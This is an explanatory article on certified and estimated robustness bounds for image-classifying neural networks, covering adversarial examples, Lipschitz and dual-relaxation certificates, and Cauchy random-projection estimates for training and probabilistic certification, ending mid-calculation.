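# Provable and estimated robustness bounds for neural networks: when an approximation is acceptable

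## What a robustness certificate claims and how a number can fall short of it

A neural network that classifies images takes in pixel values, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. In 2013 and 2014, two research groups, led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy, independently showed that a very small change to the input can change the prediction. Szegedy's group called such a changed input an adversarial example. It looks the same as the original to a person, but the network misclassifies it. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), describes a recurring pattern since then, in which researchers show that a new defence withstands the known attacks, and then a better attack weakens it.

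A robustness certificate is a computed statement that no change below a certain size, however it is made, can alter the network's prediction on a given input. Exact certificates take a lot of computation, often too much to be practical, so researchers use approximations. Some of these are harmless, but others mean that the certificate may be false.

A proof that small changes to an input are harmless needs a definition of "small". The usual definition fixes a norm, which measures the length of a change, and a distance ε. The perturbation ball is the set of all inputs within distance ε of the original. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the length of a change is the largest change to any single value, so in a ball of radius 0.1 every pixel can change by up to 0.1 at the same time. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the ordinary straight-line length.

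The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of its closest competitor, so the prediction changes when the margin falls below zero. The robust radius is the distance from the input to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. A certificate at radius ε is a claim that the robust radius is larger than ε. The claim is only about stability, so, as Brau and colleagues point out, a network that is confidently wrong at some input can have a valid certificate that it stays wrong throughout the ball of radius ε around that input. The usual summary figure is therefore certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and that are certified at a given radius.

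### Attacks and certificates approach from opposite sides

An attack searches for an adversarial example. If it finds one, the robust radius can be no larger than the distance from the original input to that example, so a successful attack gives an upper bound on the radius. A certificate has to give a lower bound, a distance within which no adversarial example exists.

A failed attack gives no bound of either sort. An attack uses heuristics to check a few points in the ball around an image, and even a tiny image has far too many to try them all. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, put the number of neighbours of a single 28-by-28-pixel digit at over 10²⁰⁰. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, conclude from a failed attack only that this specific attack found no adversarial example.

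On networks small enough to analyze exactly, one can measure how often an attack misses an adversarial example that exists. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encoded the network and the ball as linear and whole-number constraints and used a solver to determine whether an adversarial example exists. In one test, on a classifier of handwritten digits, each pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) could change by up to 0.4. A strong gradient-based attack caused errors on 39.22% of the test images. The exact figure was 48.98%, so the attack missed an existing adversarial example for nearly one image in ten. The best earlier certificate had put the error at no more than 62.49%, which was correct but far too pessimistic. The attack was most likely to miss when the nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the ball, and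 these borderline inputs are where one would most want a reliable answer.

A certification method is sound if it never certifies an input whose prediction can change within the ball. It is complete if, given enough time, it certifies every robust input. Tjeng and colleagues' solver is both. Most practical methods are sound but incomplete. They compute a lower bound on the worst margin in the ball and certify the input only if that bound is positive. If it isn't, either the input is vulnerable or the bound is too loose, and the method doesn't determine which.

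Settling for that is reasonable because complete verification is NP-complete for the common networks built from ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise), as Li, Xie and Li (2020) note in *SoK*, a survey of the field. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a constant fraction of the radius that a complete method would certify.

A verifier based on a sound proof can still give wrong results if the program doesn't implement the proof correctly. In the 2023 edition of an annual verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported success on every instance of one benchmark, and no other entrant found a counterexample. The result was later found to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test for this kind of error. They trained 26 networks to misclassify particular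 points inside the ball, 206 in all, and to resist attack almost everywhere else. They kept the wrong class's lead at each planted point small, because a large lead made the point easier for attacks to find, and they discarded any point that a stronger attack could still find. A verifier is wrong if it certifies an input whose ball contains one of the remaining points. The test exposed bugs in three established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. The competition has since adopted the idea, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark with hidden counterexamples of the same type.

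### The simplest certificate, and how to break it

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. If L is the constant of the network's score function, measured in the ℓ2 norm, then moving the input by a distance d moves the vector of scores by at most L × d. The margin is a difference between two entries of that vector. When a vector moves by some length, the difference between two of its entries can change by at most √2 times that length (the extreme case is one entry going down while the other goes up by the same amount). So the margin falls by at most √2 × L × d, and the prediction cannot change as long as

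d < margin / (√2 × L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved the certificate in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. Brau and colleagues give versions for other norms, replacing the factor √2 with 2 for ℓ∞ and 1 for ℓ1. Computing the certificate takes one pass through the network if L is already known.

The true Lipschitz constant L is usually unknown, so the formula uses a substitute. If the substitute is too large, the certified radius is smaller than it could be, but the certificate is still valid. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that their upper bound on L was about 40 times too large for an ordinarily trained network, which makes the certificate nearly useless but not false. If the substitute is too small, the certified radius is too large, and the error can't be detected from the output.

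A linear score shows this with numbers small enough to check by hand. Suppose there are two inputs and two classes, and that the margin changes by 3 for each unit of change in the first input and by 4 for each unit in the second. At the input in question the margin is 2. Each input may move by 0.3, which is an ℓ∞ ball. To do the most damage, an attacker lowers both inputs by the full 0.3, which lowers the margin by 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 0.3 × 7 = 2.1. The worst margin in the ball is

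2 − 0.3 × 7 = −0.1,

so the prediction flips and the input is not robust. The 7 is the ℓ1 norm of the weights, the sum of their sizes. (No factor of 2 appears, because the weights already describe the difference between the two scores.) Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, use the same calculation as the starting point for their method, and note that for linear scores it is tight: some change in the ball really does reach the computed worst case. The robust radius is 2/7, or about 0.286.

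Suppose an estimation procedure returns 6 for the norm. The computed worst margin is then 2 − 0.3 × 6 = +0.2. Because the margin is positive, the program certifies an input that a single obvious move defeats. An error of one seventh in one quantity is enough to produce this false certificate.

Suppose instead that the procedure returns 8. At ε = 0.3 the method correctly issues no certificate. At ε = 0.27 the input is robust, since the true worst margin is 2 − 0.27 × 7 = +0.11, but the method computes 2 − 0.27 × 8 = −0.16 and again issues no certificate. Overestimating the norm has made the method miss a valid certificate but has not made it issue a false one.

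In a real network, gradients take the place of the weights in this example, and they vary from point to point. Raghunathan and colleagues show that a valid bound must use the largest gradient norm anywhere in the ball. The gradient at the original input is easy to compute but can be far smaller, so a "certificate" based on it is invalid for the same reason as the 6.

### Four kinds of number

Published robustness figures often look alike (a radius, or a percentage at a radius) and make quite different claims.

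| Kind of number | Claim about the input at hand | Stated chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic certificate | The prediction is constant over the ball | None; the proof involves no random draws |
| High-probability certificate | The prediction is constant over the ball | At most the failure probability, over the certifier's own random draws |
| Marginal guarantee | None | A limit on the error rate averaged over inputs from a distribution |
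| Estimate of a bound | None | None; the number may lie on the wrong side of the true bound |

The word "probability" also needs care, because a probability of error can be taken over the certifier's random draws, future inputs, or random perturbations within the ball.

Cohen and colleagues prove a robustness guarantee that is probabilistic because the certifier relies on random samples. Their method, randomized smoothing, replaces the network with a new classifier that returns the class the network predicts most often when Gaussian noise corrupts the input. Nobody can compute these frequencies exactly, so a procedure called CERTIFY draws noise samples (100,000 in the main experiments) and derives a radius from the counts. With the failure probability set to 0.001, each run has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of returning a radius that is too large. This bound holds for each input separately,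 even one chosen by an adversary, as long as the noise is fresh. A sceptical user can also rerun the procedure with new noise.

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace a compute-intensive certificate with a stand-in that needs little compute and is tuned on a sample of representative inputs. They guarantee that, on average over many future inputs, the stand-in falsely approves at most a chosen fraction α, where a false approval is one given to an input whose prediction an attacker has flipped. They state that the guarantee does not hold for any particular input, class or subpopulation, and that the actual rate can exceed α for one fixed tuning sample. With α at 5%, every input in a class that makes up 5% of the total could in principle be falsely approved. Because α is a share of all inputs rather than of approvals, up to a tenth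 of the stand-in's approvals may be false if it approves only half of the inputs.

The wording does not always make clear which probability is meant. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) correctly describe their calibrated radius as a high-probability lower bound. But the probability in their central proposition is taken over the tuning sample, the test input and the noise used in tuning, so the guarantee is marginal under the definitions above. If the method is wrong about a particular image, rerunning it on that image will give the same wrong answer.

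### Why a low failure rate under random changes does not exclude an attack

The remaining option is to keep the input fixed and estimate what share of the ball around it changes the prediction. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) defines robustness as the probability that a random perturbation, for instance one drawn uniformly from the ball, changes the prediction. Plain sampling estimates very small probabilities poorly, so the paper uses multi-level splitting. The program draws 10,000 random perturbations and keeps the 10% that come closest to causing a failure. It copies these until it has 10,000 again, moves each copy at random without letting it get further from failure than that stage's cutoff, and repeats. Multiplying the shares kept at each stage gives the estimate. If the running product drops below a preset threshold,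 the program stops and reports zero.

They tested this on a small collision-detection network with 500 properties to check. Exact methods had shown that 172 of these could fail. Splitting found a failure for all 172, but plain sampling with 10¹⁰ random draws missed eight of them, even though the network has only six inputs.

The linear example illustrates the effect of adding inputs. With two inputs, the harmful part of the ball is a small triangle in one corner of a square, and a random perturbation lands in it once in 864 draws. If the same total weight is spread over 100 inputs, each with weight 0.07, and the margin stays at 2 and the allowed change at 0.3, the worst case is still −0.1, and the attacker still reaches it by lowering every input by 0.3. But a random perturbation lands in the harmful part less than once in 10¹²⁰ draws, because nearly all the inputs would have to fall by almost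 the full 0.3 at once. In one experiment, Webb and colleagues set their threshold at e⁻²⁵⁰, roughly 10⁻¹⁰⁹. An accurate estimate for this input would fall below that threshold, so the program would report a failure probability of zero even though anyone who can read the weights can flip the prediction.

Webb and colleagues concede that, against an effective adversary, the distance to the closest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are, and that the counterexamples may even occupy a set of probability zero. They argue that the share of harmful perturbations is more informative in the many applications that face chance disturbances and have some acceptable level of risk. That seems right for sensor noise, but estimating this share is different from certifying that no harmful perturbation exists within a given set. Cohen and colleagues also object that the splitting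 estimate appears to lack a formal high-probability guarantee.

*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) still uses this measure, defining it as the proportion of perturbed inputs that keep their label and contrasting it with the worst case. Mu and Lim object to how such results read once sampling error is included, because the claim becomes a probability about a probability about a probability, with a tolerance to choose at each level.

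### Training and certification

A bound on a network's worst case can be used in training or in certification. In training, the bound is part of the objective that an optimiser adjusts the weights to improve. Certification happens after training, with the weights fixed, and the bound it computes is a claim about the finished network.

A bad bound used in training may produce a worse network, but no claim about the network depends on it, and a sound check afterwards will show whatever robustness the network has. If the bad bound is used for certification, it becomes part of the claim, as the 6 did. Tsuzuku and colleagues use a quick estimate of the Lipschitz constant during training and require a true upper bound for certification.

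The direction of the error may still matter in training. An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that an optimiser using such a bound drifts towards points where the bound is loose and the network only looks robust, while an upper bound pushes it away from them. By training on an upper bound, they obtained a digit classifier with 4.2% ordinary error and a certificate that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could push the error above 35%. Their argument is plausible but doesn't settle the matter, because Tjeng and colleagues ran their exact solver on a different small network, trained only against attacks, and found an error of 9.74% under the same allowed change.

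In each of the following cases, the question is at which stage, training or certification, an approximate bound may replace a valid one. The answer depends on which way the approximation errs, what any stated probability ranges over, and whether someone checks the finished network with a sound method.

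## Training with a bound estimated by random projections

Raghunathan and colleagues trained on a valid upper bound, but their method covers only networks with one hidden layer. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained deeper networks on a different kind of bound, which took so much computation that the networks had to stay small. Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, reduced the computation by replacing the most demanding parts of the bound with random estimates. Such an estimate overstates a network's robustness about half the time, so it cannot serve as a certificate, but it worked well for training.

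### A bound on the margin from one backward pass

Suppose that, over the perturbation ball, the input to a ReLU unit stays between a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit u. If both limits are positive, the unit passes its input through unchanged, and if both are negative, it always outputs zero. Either way, it acts as a linear function over the ball. The difficulty comes from units whose limits lie on opposite sides of zero, because their input range includes the ReLU's kink.

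For these units, Wong and Kolter replace the graph with the smallest convex shape that contains it, a triangle whose upper edge runs from (ℓ, 0) to (u, u). With ℓ = −1 and u = 3, the real unit outputs 0 for an input of 0, but the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.75. The relaxed network can therefore produce every output the real one can, as well as some it can't. If the relaxed network's margin stays positive throughout the ball, so does the real network's.

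Finding the worst relaxed margin means solving a linear program, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. This program has a variable for every unit, and solving it for every image and every competing class during training would be far too slow. But every linear program has a companion problem, its dual, and any admissible solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the linear program's minimum. Training can therefore use a reasonable dual solution without finding the best one.

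Wong and Kolter showed that a backward pass through the network produces such a solution. The pass starts at the output with a vector that selects the difference between two class scores, with its sign reversed. It multiplies by the transposed weights of each layer in turn. At each ReLU unit it multiplies by 1 if both limits are positive, by 0 if both are negative, and by u/(u − ℓ) if they lie on opposite sides of zero. Call the vectors along the way ν, and the one that arrives at the input ν₁. The bound on the margin is then

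J = −ν₁ᵀx − Σ νᵢ₊₁ᵀbᵢ − ε‖ν₁‖₁ + Σ ℓⱼ[νⱼ]₊

where x is the input, the bᵢ are the bias terms of the layers, and [νⱼ]₊ means νⱼ if it is positive and zero otherwise. The last sum runs over the units whose limits lie on opposite sides of zero.

The first two terms give the margin that a purely linear network would have at the original input. The third is the most an attacker can subtract by moving every input value by ε, and has the same form as the 0.3 × 7 in the linear example above. The fourth accounts for the looseness that the triangles introduce, and is never positive because ℓ is negative for these units. If J is positive for every competing class, the input has a deterministic certificate.

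A network with one input and one hidden unit is small enough to work through. Let x = 1 and ε = 2, let the unit read the input directly (so its limits are −1 and 3), and let the margin be 4 minus the unit's output. The backward pass gives ν₁ = 0.75, and

J = 4 − 0.75 − 2 × 0.75 − 0.75 = 1.

This equals the true worst margin, which the network reaches at x = 3. With many units, the relaxation can combine outputs that no single input produces together, so J is usually below the true worst margin and never above it.

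### Why the exact bound is expensive

The formula requires the limits ℓ and u of every unit. Wong and Kolter compute them with the same formula, working forward one layer at a time and treating each unit as if it were the network's output. The program must therefore compute a vector ν₁ and its ℓ1 norm for every hidden unit as well as for every pair of classes.

The bias terms take little computation because they are linear, so one pass with the bias vector gives their total for every unit of the next layer. The ℓ1 norm is a sum of absolute values, so the program has to compute each entry separately before adding. Adding 3 and −4 first and then taking the absolute value would give 1 instead of 7. Computing the entries takes one pass for every input value, or 784 for a 28-by-28-pixel digit, and another for every unit whose limits lie on opposite sides of zero. In the worst case, both the number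 of passes and the computation per pass grow with the size of the network, so time and memory grow with its square. Training needs even more memory because the program must store intermediate results to compute gradients.

Wong and Kolter's small digit classifier took about five hours to train for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) on one graphics card. They estimated that this was roughly 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training takes, and listed random projections as one possible way to reduce it.

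### Estimating a sum of absolute values

When only weighted sums of a vector's entries are easy to compute, the sum of their absolute values (the ℓ1 norm) can be estimated by drawing the weights at random from a suitable distribution. If the weights are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the weighted sum is also normal, and its standard deviation is the vector's ℓ2 norm. With independent standard Cauchy weights, the weighted sum is also Cauchy, and its scale parameter is the ℓ1 norm. The Cauchy distribution has a single peak at zero, like the normal distribution, but much heavier tails.

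Li, Hastie and Church, in *Nonlinear Estimators and Tail Bounds for Dimension Reduction in l₁*, give the short proof. Every distribution has a characteristic function, the average of e^(itz) over its draws z, and for a Cauchy distribution with scale γ this function is e^(−γ|t|). When one adds independent variables, their characteristic functions multiply. If the vector has entries w₁, w₂ and so on, the weighted sum has the characteristic function

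e^(−|w₁||t|) × e^(−|w₂||t|) × … = e^(−(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)|t|).

The dot product of a vector with independent standard Cauchy draws has a Cauchy distribution whose scale is the vector's ℓ1 norm. This property is called 1-stability. For the weights 3 and 4 in the linear example, three times one draw plus four times another has the same distribution as seven times a single draw.

The scale can be estimated from a sample by taking the median of the absolute values. For a Cauchy variable with scale d, the probability that its absolute value is below y is (2/π) arctan(y/d). This equals one half when y = d, so the median absolute value is d. The program therefore draws r independent columns of random numbers, computes r weighted sums, and takes the median of their absolute values. Averaging the absolute values would fail, because the tails are so heavy that the expected absolute value is infinite.

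The program fills a matrix with Cauchy draws, one row per input value and r columns, and passes it through the layers of the dual network. This gives r weighted sums for every unit in a layer at once, and the medians are the estimated norms. In the fourth term of J, [ν]₊ = (|ν| + ν)/2, so half of the term is another sum of absolute values, which a second random matrix can estimate, and the other half is linear and requires one extra vector. For a fixed r, the amount of computation now grows in proportion to the size of the network. Computing the gradient also takes less memory, because the gradient flows back only through the entries that supplied the medians.

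### The size and direction of the error

For large r, Li and colleagues show, the median estimate is approximately normal around the true norm d, with variance π²d²/(4r). This follows from the general formula for the variance of a sample median, 1/(4rf²), where f is the density at the true median, here 1/(πd). The relative standard deviation is therefore

π / (2√r),

or about 50% with 10 columns, 22% with 50 and 16% with 100. These are large errors, and reducing them is expensive. A standard deviation of 5% would take nearly 1,000 columns, more than the 784 passes that the exact norm of ν₁ requires for a digit. The method only saves anything if its user can live with a rough answer.

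About half of the estimates fall below the true norm, which is unsafe because J subtracts the norm. In the linear example, the true norm is 7, and any estimate below 6.67 produces a false certificate. With 50 columns, this would happen in about four draws out of ten. In a deep network, the errors also compound. An underestimated norm in an early layer makes the limits ℓ and u too narrow, and the relaxation of the later layers may then exclude values that the units actually take.

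The average estimate is nevertheless above the true norm, because the overestimates are larger than the underestimates. Li and colleagues call this bias severe for 20 or fewer columns and negligible above 50. With 11 columns, their formula puts the average about 12% too high.

A reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, which published the paper, asked whether the approximation had degenerate cases. An appendix plots the estimator's relative error for a convolutional layer with random weights and after robust training, at 10, 50 and 100 columns. The errors are roughly normal in every plot, and Wong and colleagues report no degenerate cases.

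### Results on digits and small photographs

Wong and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a data set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They report robust error, an upper bound on the share of test images that the network could misclassify under any attack within the ball. Exact training was easy to run only on MNIST, so the direct comparison uses MNIST.

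| Data and allowed change (ℓ∞) | Network | Hidden units | Norms in training | Robust error | Ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small | 4,804 | Exact | 4.48% | 1.26% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small | 4,804 | 50 columns | 4.99% | 1.37% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Large | 28,064 | 50 columns | 3.67% | 1.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Small | 6,244 | 50 columns | 52.75% | 38.91% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Large | 62,464 | 50 columns | 46.59% | 31.28% |
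| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Residual | 107,496 | 50 columns | 46.11% | 31.72% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Residual | 107,496 | 50 columns | 78.22% | 71.33% |

On the small MNIST network, training with estimated norms gave a robust error half a percentage point higher than exact training, a difference of 51 of the 10,000 test images. The paper describes this as no degradation from previous work, which is fair if previous work means the 5.82% that Wong and Kolter had reported for the same architecture. The increase over exact training may be partly due to chance. For ℓ2 perturbations, where normal random numbers replace Cauchy ones, robust error in the same comparison was slightly lower after training with projections (56.32%) than after exact training (56.48%).

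With ten columns, individual estimates are off by about 50%, but training still reached a test error comparable to that of exact training. An epoch took less than a minute on one graphics card and used under 700 megabytes of memory, whereas the earlier method needed gigabytes and hours of training.

The gap between training error and test error was also smaller with projections. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the noise, which forces the network to do well under more variable conditions. This is plausible because noise in training often prevents overfitting. Some of the narrowing could also come from the measurement. When J is positive for most training images, noise moves more of them below zero than above it, so the training error computed from noisy bounds is too high.

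The estimate helps most with larger networks. In a test on a single convolutional layer, the exact method ran out of memory at just over 50,000 hidden units, while the estimate handled 4.2 million in under a second. This made it possible to train the residual network in the table, which has connections that skip over layers. Training took 28 minutes per epoch, or about 28 hours for all 60 epochs. The network's robust error was 46.11%, compared with 80% for the best earlier verified result at the same radius. Wong and colleagues lowered robust error to 36.41% by chaining several networks, each trained on the images that the previous ones couldn't certify, though ordinary error rose to 35.93%.

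Once random projections had reduced the computation needed for the norms, the looseness of the bound became the main limit. At the larger radius of 8/255, the large CIFAR-10 network had a robust error of 83.43%, worse than the small network's 79.25%. Wong and colleagues explain that minimising the bound penalises the weights so strongly that many filters shrink to exactly zero, which leaves much of the network's capacity unused. More accurate estimates of the norms would not prevent this.

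### Why the noise does little harm

Training adjusts the weights in small steps, each based on a batch of 50 images. With 60,000 training digits, 60 epochs take 72,000 steps. The program draws new random numbers at each step, so overestimates at some steps largely cancel underestimates at others.

This cancellation works especially well for the Cauchy estimate because, for any given vector, the estimate is the true norm multiplied by a random factor whose distribution depends only on r. The average estimate is therefore a fixed multiple of the true norm, whatever the weights are, and its gradient points in the same direction as the exact norm's. With 11 columns the multiple is about 1.12, so the upward bias in the term ε‖ν₁‖₁ has the same average effect as training against a ball 12% larger.

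The noise doesn't average out completely, because the training loss is a curved function of J. The usual loss curves upwards, so noise in J raises its average value. The noise is proportional to the norm, so this increase is largest where the norm is large. The optimiser can reduce it by shrinking the norm, and a robust network needs small norms anyway. The effect of errors in the limits of early layers is harder to analyse, and the experiments are better evidence of it than the theory.

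The second reason is that an exact J, computed after training, depends only on the final weights, the input and ε, so it doesn't matter whether the weights came from exact gradients, noisy gradients or a faulty training program. Wong and Kolter state that their guarantees hold for any ReLU network "independently from how the network was trained". An exact check also needs less memory after training than during it, because the program no longer has to store anything for gradients.

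How the network was trained affects whether the certificate is useful. For an ordinarily trained digit classifier, Wong and Kolter's bound on the robust error was 100%, which is valid but uninformative. Raghunathan and colleagues compared two networks with the same architecture, one trained on their bound and one on Wong and Kolter's, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1.

| Network trained on | Error under a strong attack | Raghunathan and colleagues' bound | Wong and Kolter's bound |
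|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues' bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

All four bounds are valid, but each is informative only for the network trained on it. A training estimate therefore has to stay close enough to the bound used for certification that the finished network passes. It doesn't have to be as conservative as that bound at any given step.

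### Fixed projections and biased estimates

The averaging argument depends on fresh random draws. Suppose the program drew one matrix at the start and kept it for all 72,000 steps. If one of its columns were (4, −3), the weights 3 and 4 would give a weighted sum of 12 − 12 = 0, so the estimate from that column would be 0, although the norm is 7. With 50 columns and 784 inputs, every weighted sum is zero throughout a space of at least 734 dimensions. The optimiser could lower the estimate, and so the loss, without making ν₁ any smaller, by moving it towards this space.

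Research on data compression shows how serious this can be. A linear sketch uses a fixed matrix to reduce a long vector to a few weighted sums, from which a program estimates a property such as the norm. Hardt and Woodruff (2012) proved in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* that no such sketch can reliably estimate the ℓ2 norm, even to within a large constant factor, once someone chooses inputs in response to its earlier answers. The attacker needs only a polynomial number of queries and never sees the matrix. A corollary extends the result to other norms, including ℓ1. *Lifting Linear Sketches* (2025) gives an attack on sketches with whole-number entries, so the weakness does not depend on infinitely precise arithmetic.

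Some defences limit what each answer reveals about the matrix. According to *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (2026), for the ℓ2 norm these defences support on the order of k² adaptive queries with k measurements, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 50 measurements that is about 2,500 queries, and training on MNIST reaches that many steps in just over two epochs. An optimiser also gets more information about the matrix than Hardt and Woodruff's attacker, because its gradients pass through the matrix itself.

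These are worst-case results, and they don't prove that training with fixed projections would fail. The same weights must work for thousands of images and hidden units at once, so the optimiser may have little room to exploit the matrix. But there is no reason to take the risk, because drawing a new matrix is a known remedy and takes almost no extra computation. Hardt and Woodruff mention this remedy but object that it is often unavailable because the original data exist only in compressed form. That objection doesn't apply to training, where the weights are always available.

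If the estimate were biased rather than noisy, the effect would depend on the type of bias. If every estimate of ‖ν₁‖₁ were 20% too low, that term would match training for a ball 20% smaller, and fewer images would pass an exact check at the intended radius. Increasing ε during training would correct for this. A bias that varies with the weights is worse, because training can favour weights for which the estimate most overstates robustness. Raghunathan and colleagues raise this objection to training on attacks, and more steps or larger batches do not remove the problem. Biased bounds can still produce good networks, and some of the strongest current methods use them deliberately.

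### Batch statistics, and what later methods kept

The paper contains a second shortcut of this kind, for batch normalisation. This common layer rescales each unit's values using their mean and variance over the current batch of images. A bound for one image can't properly account for this scaling, because it depends on all the images in the batch. During training, Wong and colleagues treat the mean and variance as constants, which they describe as a heuristic. The finished network uses stored values that really are constants, so certification doesn't need this approximation.

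They found that batch normalisation could speed up convergence but loosened the bound. It centres the values around zero, so more units have a negative lower limit and a positive upper limit, and the relaxation is less accurate for those units. Even so, a 2021 certified training method combined batch normalisation with a specialised initialisation and regularisation, and obtained better results from shorter training schedules (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*).

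*Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization* (2020) later used the Cauchy estimate in a method that trains one layer at a time. The leading methods now rely on interval bound propagation, which carries only a lower and an upper limit for each unit from one layer to the next. Its bounds are looser than those of the triangle relaxation, and Kaulen and colleagues call it perhaps surprising that it gives the best results. It needs no random projections, because intervals already take little compute. Training and certification are still separate, and researchers now usually check the finished network with a complete verifier, which is far more precise than the bound used in training.

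## Certifying the trained network with a stated probability

Training with median estimates does not certify the network on any image, because each estimate is about as likely to fall below the true norm as above it. Wong and colleagues offer two ways to certify the network after training. Computing the norms exactly gives a deterministic certificate. When exact computation is infeasible, they suggest a different estimator whose probability of underestimating the norm has a known upper limit, which gives a high-probability certificate.

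### Computing the bound exactly

The exact method evaluates the same formula J, but with true norms instead of medians. Because there are no gradients to store, the program can pass the input values through the dual network a few at a time, add the absolute values to a running total for each unit, and discard the rest. Memory is then no longer an obstacle, although the number of passes stays the same.

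Some of the norms take almost no computation. Locus Lab (2019), which produced both papers, explains in a tutorial that each unit in the first hidden layer is a weighted sum of the input values. Its limits are its value at the original input, plus or minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

The tutorial also works through a small example of certification without random estimates, using 12 randomly labeled points in a plane. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units, trained in the ordinary way, classified all 12 correctly, and solving the relaxed linear program certified eight of them. For three of the other four, the ball crossed the boundary between the classes, so no valid method could have certified them. The fourth was robust, but the relaxation was too loose to prove it. After training on J itself, the network had a certificate at all 12 points.

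### An estimator with a known tail

The median estimator takes the median of the absolute values of r weighted sums, where each sum follows a Cauchy distribution whose scale is the true norm d. Li, Hastie and Church (2007), in *Nonlinear Estimators and Tail Bounds for Dimension Reduction in l1*, also analysed the geometric mean, which multiplies the r absolute values together and takes the r-th root. If three sums have absolute values 2, 7 and 24.5, their product is 343 and the geometric mean estimate is 7, while their ordinary average is about 11.2.

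The geometric mean works because it averages logarithms, which makes extreme draws matter much less. A sum that is 1,000 times too large, for example, has a natural logarithm that is only 6.9 too large. Li and colleagues show that for a Cauchy variable with scale d, the logarithm of the absolute value has mean log d and standard deviation π/2. The geometric mean is about as accurate as the median when there are many columns and more accurate when there are few.

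Certification needs a limit on the probability that the estimate is far too low. Let s be the slack, the fraction by which the certifier allows the estimate to fall short. (The papers write ε for this as well as for the size of the perturbation.) Unlike the average absolute value, the average of a fractional power is finite:

average of |x|^λ = d^λ / cos(πλ/2), for λ between −1 and 1.

Markov's inequality limits the probability that a positive quantity exceeds some level to its average divided by that level. Applying it to the estimate raised to the power −t gives

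P(estimate ≤ (1 − s)d) ≤ (1 − s)^t / cos(πt/2r)^r

for any t between 0 and r. The value of t that makes the right-hand side smallest turns it into

e^(−r·c), where c = a·arctan(a) − ½ ln(1 + a²) and a = −(2/π) ln(1 − s).

This is the lower-tail bound of Li and colleagues in slightly different notation. For small slack s, c is about 2s²/π², so halving the slack requires about four times as many columns.

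The certifier then divides the estimate by 1 − s. The result is an upper bound on the true norm with probability at least 1 − e^(−r·c). A slack of s = 0.22 increases the estimate by about 28%.

A tail bound for the median is fairly easy to derive for this purpose, although Li and colleagues mention the difficulty of deriving explicit tail bounds as one drawback of the median. The median can fall below (1 − s)d only if at least half of the columns do, and each column does so with probability (2/π) arctan(1 − s), so a binomial calculation bounds the probability. With 200 columns and a slack of 0.22, the bound is about 1.5%. An inflated median could therefore support a certificate too. The medians used in training are unsuitable because nothing corrects for the chance that they are too low.

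### Covering every estimate in the network

Every estimated quantity lowers J, so an overestimate is always safe. An overestimate in an early layer makes the limits ℓ and u wider than necessary, but they still contain every value the unit takes, so the later relaxation stays valid. A single underestimate can invalidate the proof, so all the estimates must be high enough at once.

Wong and colleagues count the estimates for the small MNIST network, whose three hidden layers have 3,136, 1,568 and 100 units. Each unit in the first hidden layer needs one norm. A unit in the second needs a norm and one further sum, for the ReLU units in the layer before it, and a unit in the third needs a norm and two further sums. The upper and lower limits share these estimates, because reversing the sign of a vector doesn't change its absolute values. The total is

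N = 3,136 + 2 × 1,568 + 3 × 100 = 6,572.

This count includes the first-layer norms, which the program can compute exactly, and omits the output layer, which needs a norm and three further sums for each of the nine competing classes, or 36 estimates in all. Removing the first-layer norms and adding these 36 estimates would make N 3,472. The numerical effect is small, but a program that left the output estimates uncorrected would not produce a valid certificate.

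The union bound covers all N estimates. It states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each estimate is too low with probability at most δ/N, the chance that any of them is too low is at most δ. The events don't have to be independent, so the same set of random columns can be used for every unit in a layer. With δ = 0.01, each estimate must fail with probability at most 1.5 in a million.

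A tail this small requires either many columns or a lot of slack. With 200 columns, a slack of 0.45 is enough, but it inflates every norm by 82%. As the slack s approaches 1, the tail goes to zero, but the inflation factor grows without limit. The formula therefore contradicts Wong and colleagues' further claim that a fixed number of columns limits how small the tail can be, though the practical problem is much as they describe.

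The method draws m independent random matrices, computes an inflated estimate from each, and keeps the largest. The largest is too low only if all m are too low, so the probability of this is the tail probability of a single estimate raised to the power m. Each estimate then needs a tail probability of at most (δ/N)^(1/m).

### The MNIST certificate in numbers

For δ = 0.01 and m = 10, the permitted tail is

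(0.01 / 6,572)^(1/10) = 0.26.

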